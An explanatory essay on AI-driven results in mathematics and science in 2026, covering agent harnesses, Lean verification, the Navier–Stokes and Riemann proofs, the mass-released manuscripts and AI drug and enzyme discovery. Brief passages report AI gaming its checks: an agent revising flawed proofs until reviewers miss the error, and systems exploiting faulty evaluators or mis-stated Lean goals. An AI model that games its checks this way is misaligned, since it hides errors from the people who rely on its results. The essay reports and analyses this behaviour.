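Mathematicians normally write in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and leave out steps that their readers can fill in. AI systems can work this way too if some agents write arguments and others look for mistakes. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system of this kind, a harness for Gemini models with no special training.

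The user discusses the problem with a coordinating agent until they agree on a question and a list of goals. The coordinator then creates a separate workstream for each goal. Within a workstream, an agent can search the literature, have another agent write and test code, or request a proof from Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. The workstream produces a draft paper with margin notes showing where each claim came from.

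Several reviewer agents then check the draft's logic, references and code. The writing agent revises it until every reviewer approves. If they never all approve, the system marks the paper as unfinished and tells the user. The proofs are entirely informal, so the system doesn't use Lean to check them.

Incomplete proofs are worth keeping because a flawed argument can still be useful. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem about finite groups, and it set one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. A reviewer found a gap in the attempted proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought its strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap.

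The agents can also correct a conjecture they are asked about. Another mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, asked about a conjecture on a sequence of coefficients. The system first calculated small cases, which showed that the conjecture failed for *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 but seemed to hold from *n* = 3 on. It then produced a proof of the corrected version. People were still checking that proof in detail when the paper came out.

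The harness seems to add a lot to the underlying model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, it raised the score from 19% to 48%, though it also had no limit on computing.

Approval from AI reviewers is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than acceptance by Lean. Zheng and colleagues found that a writing agent sometimes revises a flawed argument until the reviewers can no longer see the flaw. Suppose reviewers miss a serious error 5% of the time and an agent submits 20 different flawed proofs. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one proof gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real reviews aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but repeated review gives a wrong proof more chances to pass.

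Sometimes the writer and the reviewers never agree, and over many rounds the arguments drift further from the mathematics. The researchers also found that the models were far worse than people at judging what to do after an unexpected difficulty. Even bad arguments are neatly typeset, and mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with careful work.

### Formalisation of a finished proof

A model can also translate a complete written proof into Lean. It has to translate the theorem and its definitions, then supply every step that the written proof skipped. For example, if the written proof skips a case "by symmetry", the model has to show exactly why that case is the same as the other.

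Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about Kakeya sets. Take a cube of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves one side comes back in on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction that needs at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points whenever *p* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. When *p* is 5, that means at most 53 of the 125 points.

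A program can count the points in AlphaEvolve's constructions for primes such as 5, 13 or 17, but it can't try every prime. The researchers asked Deep Think to derive formulas for the sizes of the constructions and prove them. They then compared the formulas with the real sizes for several primes, which would have exposed many kinds of mistake. In one three-dimensional case, AlphaProof turned Deep Think's proof into a Lean proof that covers every prime of the right kind.

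The same process failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and AlphaProof couldn't handle the proof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the real sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand. The method worked only when Lean's main library, mathlib, already contained everything the proof needed.

### What acceptance by Lean guarantees

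When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file, unless the kernel has a bug. Authors can add their own axioms or leave a placeholder where a proof should be, but these are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. It's harder to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

Subtraction is a good example. On Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Now suppose that somebody wants to know whether the square root of 2 is a fraction *a*/*b*. That would mean *a*² = 2*b*², which is the same as *a*² − 2*b*² = 0, and they write in Lean:

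`∃ a b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ a^2 - 2*b^2 = 0`

The statement is that some natural numbers *a* and *b*, with *b* above zero, satisfy the equation. In ordinary mathematics none do, because the square root of 2 isn't a fraction. But if *a* and *b* are both 1, the left side becomes 1 − 2, which Lean evaluates as 0. Lean will therefore accept a correct proof of the statement, but the statement isn't about the square root of 2. Writing `a^2 = 2*b^2` or using integers, which include negative numbers, would fix the statement.

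If a definition accidentally rules out every object, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all such objects, because there is no counterexample. An expert would spot this mistake quickly, but a research theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which can be subtly wrong.

Such mistakes matter more when an AI system searches for the proof. A person who found the solution *a* = *b* = 1 would probably realise something was wrong. A system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof would be rewarded for this one too, and the mistake may make the problem far easier than the real one. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators in the same way.

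Researchers can ask an expert to read the formal statement, test a definition on familiar examples, or try to prove something absurd from it. People have also begun to check the quality of formal work as well as whether the kernel accepts it. *Turing Agent* cites a 2026 project that formalised parts of numerical analysis and included a "quality audit beyond kernel acceptance".

### Mathematical work that these methods do not score

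Finding and checking new results with AI is much easier in mathematics than in most sciences. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem for AlphaEvolve within a few hours, and on one simple problem they beat the best published result with a few dollars' worth of calls to a language model. A failed attempt uses no materials and damages no equipment. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score every attempt.

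But much of what mathematicians do has no such score, including choosing which theorems are worth proving. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it can confirm that 1,003 + 2,004 = 3,007, along with endless other true statements that nobody would want to publish.

Conjectures are somewhat easier to score than definitions, since a program can test a conjecture on small cases and measure how long attempts to prove it keep failing. But a random claim about the digits of prime numbers could pass both tests and still be uninteresting. Definitions aren't true or false. A good one makes later theorems simpler or shows that two subjects are connected, and that may take decades to become clear. Whole theories are hard to score for the same reason, since they consist largely of choices about what to define and which questions to ask.

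AI systems can make suggestions about all of these, and the AI co-mathematician helps users refine their questions. Zheng and colleagues report that mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve put a lot of effort into deciding exactly which problem to give it. They also think that AI reviewers are good at catching algebraic slips and missing references but can't yet judge whether a result is deep or important.

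Georgiev and colleagues ran into this in their work on Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve found a promising construction in three dimensions. The evaluator had scored it only on size, not simplicity, and its surfaces were so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing it. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces, added some randomness and got a better result than either AlphaEvolve's or the best previously published one.

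## Open mathematical problems solved by AI, and what mathematicians still do

During 2026 AI companies announced solutions to open problems faster than mathematicians could read them. An announcement is only the first of four stages that a new result has to pass:

1. Announced: somebody says that an AI system has solved the problem.
2. Machine-checked: Lean, or a similar program, accepts a formal proof.
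3. Confirmed: specialists agree that the proof answers the question people were asking, and that nobody had answered it before.
4. Understood: mathematicians can explain why the result is true and use its ideas elsewhere.

Specialists can check a proof line by line instead of using a machine, but this can be slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were only 99% sure the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then organised a computer check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

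Formalisation is now much quicker. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In April 2026 he laughed when asked whether AI would help. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI did the work a few months later in 11 days. So most of the arguments in 2026 were about the third and fourth stages.

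### From a false alarm to real solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. SoylentNews reported that Weil deleted the post. The proof checker Lean wouldn't have caught the mistake, because it doesn't check whether a proof is new.

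The next claim was better but still didn't impress specialists. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which is roughly the question of whether every large enough number is a sum of certain powers. The model took six hours, and a proof checker accepted the result. But Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that the version without the condition follows from a known theorem. Nobody had noticed this for years. Aristotle had solved a problem that Erdős wrote down, but it was much easier than the one he seems to have had in mind.

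In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the first AI result that mathematicians widely admired. It disproved Erdős's conjecture that, however *n* points are arranged on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the disproof was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself, and not just as a sign of what might come. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work, which would put it partway into the fourth stage.

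The ten advances in that title came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Each one solved or made substantial progress on an old problem, and OpenAI said that none of these problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but the model had started from a more advanced point than OpenAI suggested.

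### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. For about a century, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point within a finite time. They call such a point a singularity and say that the solution "blows up". Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would show that the equations stop describing reality in some extreme cases.

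In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, put this question on a list of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. That year the mathematician Alain Connes said the problems "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a blow-up in three dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof, if it stands, by a wide margin the most important an AI model had found up to then. The company ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. Formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.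 The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's best public model.

Outsiders couldn't check the result when OpenAI first described it on a press call, because the company hadn't yet published the proof, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI later released a 166-page manuscript and the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. De Moura says that members of the Lean community also ran the proof through checkers they had built.

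Specialists were slower to confirm that the proof settles the problem, and Superinteressante reported that they were still debating whether it answers the original question. In early December Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, which relays BBC reporting, said people had not yet verified the proof with the same certainty as the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It seems fair to call the argument valid and the Millennium problem probably solved.

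The Clay Institute can't award a prize before late 2028, because its rules require publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money.

#### Who deserves the credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution. They had been working on the problem with several AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster announced that they had found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid with no internal friction. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction, which tends to smooth out a flow and so makes a blow-up harder to produce. Specialists saw the Euler result as a step towards a Navier–Stokes blow-up. The pair also published Lean proofs that anyone could check.

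Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. He also said it had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied using their work and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently by totally different means. But Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. Bubeck said the model produced that proof over the weekend, which was after the date when Buckmaster believes the news had reached OpenAI.

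Whoever is right, the underlying method, called forcing, came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI also says that it started the project because of rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours were valuable because they suggested that the problem wasn't hopeless, and few companies would spend millions of dollars on one that might be. The AI carried a human method through to the end in under four days, which is an extraordinary achievement but a narrower one than finding the approach without help.

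On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it, so it was still at the first stage.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another claims to settle the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. OpenAI had consulted a new independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about the release, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel did not endorse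 the findings.

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and mathematicians had to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection by then.

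Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Opinions about the writing varied even more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof.

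Buzzard read 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This is one reader's view of 4% of the collection, but it suggests that many of the "hundreds of open problems" may not be ones that specialists cared about.

### The Riemann hypothesis

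The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627, so its error is 129. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to the zeta function, which takes in one complex number (a number with two parts, like a point on a map) and gives back another. The points where the result is zero determine how large the errors can get. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on one line, where the first part of the number is exactly 1/2. If he was right, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error in the number of primes up to *x* is less than

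√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

For one million, that limit is about 550.

Claude had already tried the problem and failed, though Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an attempt had produced a smaller result about the zeta function. Alpöge then worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, an established technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested setting the chain's length to the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he hadn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

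On 20 November he released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Many newspapers called this a claim, which was right for about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop Lean and its main library certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. They gave four reasons:

- The formal statement was already in the library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
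- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in the library.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. People also ran the checks on an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. The statement was already in the library, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have proved a version that was easier by mistake, which is what Aristotle did with problem 124. Sutherland, who ran his own checks, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

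The proof has therefore passed the second stage. It also proves the right statement, since the joint certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). These functions describe how primes divide among groups such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Even broader versions remain open.

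The certified proof also supports a claim in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. If all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, this claim is true even if OpenAI's own argument has a gap.

The proof has hardly entered the fourth stage. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, noted that no human fully understands it yet. But its 17 million lines contain a lot of padding. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut them to about 76,000, less than 0.5% of the original. Some articles give the original proof's length as 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has apologised for a joke about that figure.

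Alessandro Masullo had worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years without AI, and the announcement prompted him to release an unfinished draft of about 900 pages. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers the draft credible, but it still has gaps. If Masullo can fill them, he will have reached the same theorem as Alpöge at about the same time, after working for roughly a hundred times as long.

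The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The undecided question is about credit, since Bridson called the announcement historically significant.

### How often the attempts fail

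Companies choose which successes to announce, so a fair picture also needs the failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions behind its ten published advances would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read this as the cost of each solution and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve.

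Better figures are available for a few sets of problems:

| Problems | System | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Erdős set, fixed budget | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Epoch AI's Erdős set, all attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 5 (reported) | 7% |
| OpenAI's October evaluation | Unreleased model | About 4,000 | About 234 (claimed) | 6% |
| Millennium problems, September | Unreleased model | 6 | 1 | 17% |

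The October figure counts only the families that OpenAI claims to have fully solved. It could be too low, because the company published only results it considered significant, or too high, because most of the main results had no Lean proof. The sets also differ in difficulty, so the table can't show which model is better.

Spending more on the Erdős problems helped only a little. GPT-6 Astra's five proofs reportedly cost more than $220,000 in total, an average of more than $44,000 each. The two from the official test cost at most about $10,000 each. The problems left after the first attempt are harder on average, and a model may repeat the same unsuccessful ideas when it tries again.

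The September effort was also less efficient than the headlines suggested. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. More than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the company announced no solution to the other five Millennium problems. Still, solving one of six Millennium problems in a week would be a major achievement for a university department.

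### What mathematicians say is missing

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get "any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. For him, the aim was always to understand why a blow-up happens, not just to learn whether it does. Infobae described a joint statement with more than 8,000 signatures, whose signatories complained that OpenAI had rushed out the result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work.

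Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, was just as critical of the manuscript, which doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the main idea connects to other subjects. A mathematician who wants to learn about a different equation needs this information. Buckmaster hopes that a better understanding of Navier–Stokes will provide new tools for studying fluids, but knowing only that a blow-up exists doesn't provide them.

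One reply is that people can write the explanation later. Gómez-Serrano partly agrees. He thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". A checked proof is a better starting point than an unchecked one because a reader can look for the ideas without worrying that a mistake later in the proof will make the work worthless. The Riemann proof is already much shorter, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of its methods. Conrad, however, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand.

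The reply is convincing for a few famous theorems, which will attract enough readers, but much weaker for the other October manuscripts. The list of summaries alone is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming. If explaining each of the 372 families took one specialist a month, explaining them all would take 31 years of work, and the model could produce many more in the meantime. AI may learn to write good explanations itself, but its current ones are a large part of the problem.

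Choosing which problems to solve is another gap. People chose the Erdős problems and the Millennium problems, and decades of human work had shown that they were worth solving. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model poses its own problems. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already invent questions that have clear answers, although Buzzard's seven relevant papers out of 30 suggest that it isn't yet very good at picking interesting ones.

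It is harder to say whether AI has produced new concepts. In March 2026 Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Understanding AI quoted him after the proof appeared. The proof is so long and rough that it is still impossible to say which of these it contains, if either. The theta lifts it uses aren't new, so a new connection seems more likely than a new type of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof used a method that people had already developed.

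### Proving conjectures and doing mathematics

AI now appears to be better than the best humans at proving conjectures that have already been stated precisely. Mathematicians had tried hard to solve the unit-distance problem, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and AI played a central part in all three results within six months. These results don't prove that AI leads, because there has been no head-to-head test. But if humans still lead, there must be problems that they can solve and well-funded AI systems can't, and after the events of 2026 it is hard to believe that there are many.

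The lead is clearest for AI systems that work with experts. Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann project, and perhaps no system would have found the proof without him, but he thinks Claude was well ahead of him by the end. Nobody has shown how well a model working alone would do against a strong mathematician using the same model. That comparison matters more to a university than one between a model and a mathematician working without it.

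There is much less reason to think that AI leads in mathematics as a whole. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Her comparison understates the proof's value, because people who had no part in it can use the theorem. Many published papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption. But those papers exist because mathematicians noticed which consequences were interesting, and they developed the subject for more than 160 years without a proof.

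People still do most of the work of choosing problems, inventing definitions and explaining results. It isn't clear how much of this is due to a real weakness in AI and how much to what companies have asked it to do, since a solved Millennium problem makes a better announcement than a useful definition. A concept introduced by an AI system and adopted by mathematicians in their papers would be stronger evidence that AI can do this kind of work.

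## Scientific discoveries that need experiments

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a biologist testing a drug has to grow cells, add the drug and wait. This is one reason AI has progressed much faster on theorems than on the other breakthroughs in Ngo's forecast. AI now helps with almost every step of experimental science, but it has sped up some steps far more than others.

| Step | What AI does now | What still causes delay |
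|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Refines a goal that a scientist sets, or searches data for oddities | It can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking |
| Form a hypothesis | Produces and ranks dozens of candidates within days | Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so AI can't learn from them |
| Design a test | Plans experiments and designs molecules | Experts still check the plan and choose what to test |
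| Run the test | Controls some automated laboratories | Cells grow at their usual speed and samples wait in queues |
| Interpret the result | Processes routine data in minutes | Less routine analysis still needs instructions from experts |
| Convince others | Drafts reports | Other laboratories have to repeat the work, and drugs need trials in patients |

A failed test usually sends the scientist back to the second step, so one project may go through the slow steps many times.

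### What counts as a breakthrough

Companies use the word "breakthrough" freely, so it needs a definition that people can check. A reasonable definition is a result that an independent laboratory has repeated and other scientists have used in their own work. Both take time, so a result from autumn 2026 may not qualify yet only because it is new.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up, easily meets this definition. Biologists looking for new gene-editing enzymes usually search databases for sequences like those of known enzymes, but distant relatives can keep a similar shape long after their sequences have changed. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that structures predicted by AlphaFold2 were key to finding previously unknown Cas13 enzymes. These belong to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system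 that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for that work, led the search. Her team has also used AI to design a DNA-cutting enzyme that doesn't exist in nature, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*.

But AlphaFold is a specialised predictor that answers one kind of question extremely well, and people chose the problem. It was already famous when Ngo made his forecast in 2023, so he almost certainly wasn't denying that such tools were possible. It was much less clear whether a general system could propose the idea behind a discovery.

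### Drug ideas tested on cells

Google's Co-Scientist runs many copies of the Gemini model in different roles. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third agent holds debates over which of two hypotheses is better and rates them with the Elo system used in chess, so a hypothesis gains points when it wins. A fourth agent combines or simplifies the best hypotheses and enters the new versions in further debates.

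Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that these ratings kept rising the longer the system ran. That is weak evidence, because AI also judges the debates. They therefore asked experts to rank four AI systems' answers to 11 problems the experts had chosen. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected from ranking at random.

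The laboratory tests are more informative. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. It produced a ranked list, cancer specialists chose five of the top 30, and three of those five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. There was already some evidence for all three. One, binimetinib, had been tested in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, with limited success when doctors gave it alone to people who had already had many treatments.

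Co-Scientist suggested giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients instead, a sensible response to that trial. But in a later analysis it picked out frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group that overlaps with the one in the disappointing trial. Its stated reason was that binimetinib avoids a harmful interaction with common antifungal drugs. That may make the drug safer for these patients, but not more effective against their cancer.

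The researchers also asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose which to test, and one of the three, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein that other scientists had already studied in the disease. KIRA6 halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one type of leukaemia cell, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-cancerous control cells. Gottweis and colleagues call this 18-fold gap promising. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would harm the control cells first.

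Results for drug combinations were also mixed. Co-Scientist proposed seven, and the drugs in five of them worked better together than expected in one type of leukaemia cell. Only two combinations did so in both cell types that the researchers tested. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue.

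These success rates are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish. If the specialists had chosen five drugs without Co-Scientist, or the laboratory had tested five from the bottom of the list, perhaps two or three would also have worked.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets the results of the experiments it proposes. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system searched for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. Cells at the back of a healthy eye engulf and clear away debris, and the system proposed boosting this process with a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors. After several rounds of tests and analysis, ripasudil had the strongest effect of the drugs tested.

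Scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. Robin's developers say it was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on debris. Robin generated the hypotheses, planned the experiments and analyzed the data, while people did the laboratory work. Its analysis agent relied heavily on prompts written by experts.

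Both papers appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026, according to Clinical Laboratory International, which quotes Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine on a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". Publication means that reviewers found the papers convincing, not that they repeated the experiments. So far the evidence comes mainly from the developers and their collaborators. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that Co-Scientist's results support only the narrow claim that, with guidance from experts, it produced candidates that worked in a dish.

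### Answers that people had already found

Co-Scientist's most striking result came from a question that a group of microbiologists had already answered. Some pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance can build their own protein shell and spread between bacteria. The microbiologists wanted to know how one family of these pieces reaches so many species. They had found that the pieces attach to tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that the tail affects which bacteria they can enter. Before publishing, they gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it the same question. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

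This is a good test of whether AI can have a scientific idea, because the group hadn't published the finding. It is a weaker test of the other steps, because the researchers knew that the question had an answer and how to ask it, and they had already done the experiments. A group that started from Co-Scientist's list would have needed months to find out whether the first suggestion was right.

A similar overlap caused an argument in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from a biology laboratory the company had set up that spring. Its scientists had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use reverse transcriptases as tools, and many of the enzymes have no known function.

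About 950 agents searched for 21 hours through a database with 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They collected more than 200,000 genes that seemed to code for the enzymes, narrowed these down to about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 to examine closely. Next to one gene, an agent noticed a second gene of unknown function and a stretch of DNA in which units of about 200 letters repeated at regular intervals. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary software sorts sequences by features that somebody has listed in advance. It would miss a pattern like this one unless somebody had listed it.

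The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claimed that the repeats and the second gene were new, and named the whole system ART. Human scientists did all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) explains that the team first reanalysed data from another group's 2022 experiment and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during infection. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw small RNAs again. It hasn't shown that the enzyme works or uses those RNAs. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the system "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", which went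 well beyond this evidence, though he also called the finding preliminary.

A scientist at the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his view that Anthropic's result matched his team's work. If he is right, people may have found ART before Claude did.

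It is harder to tell whether Claude used what the Copenhagen team had typed. A chatbot doesn't pass one user's messages to another, so the findings could have reached the agents this way only if Anthropic had trained a model on those conversations. Yoon and colleagues say their session records show an agent reading the DNA and recognising the repeats, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That explains how an agent could notice the pattern unaided, but training on the conversations could still have made the agents more likely to pick this system out of 3,500. Searching the training data for the conversations would provide better evidence.

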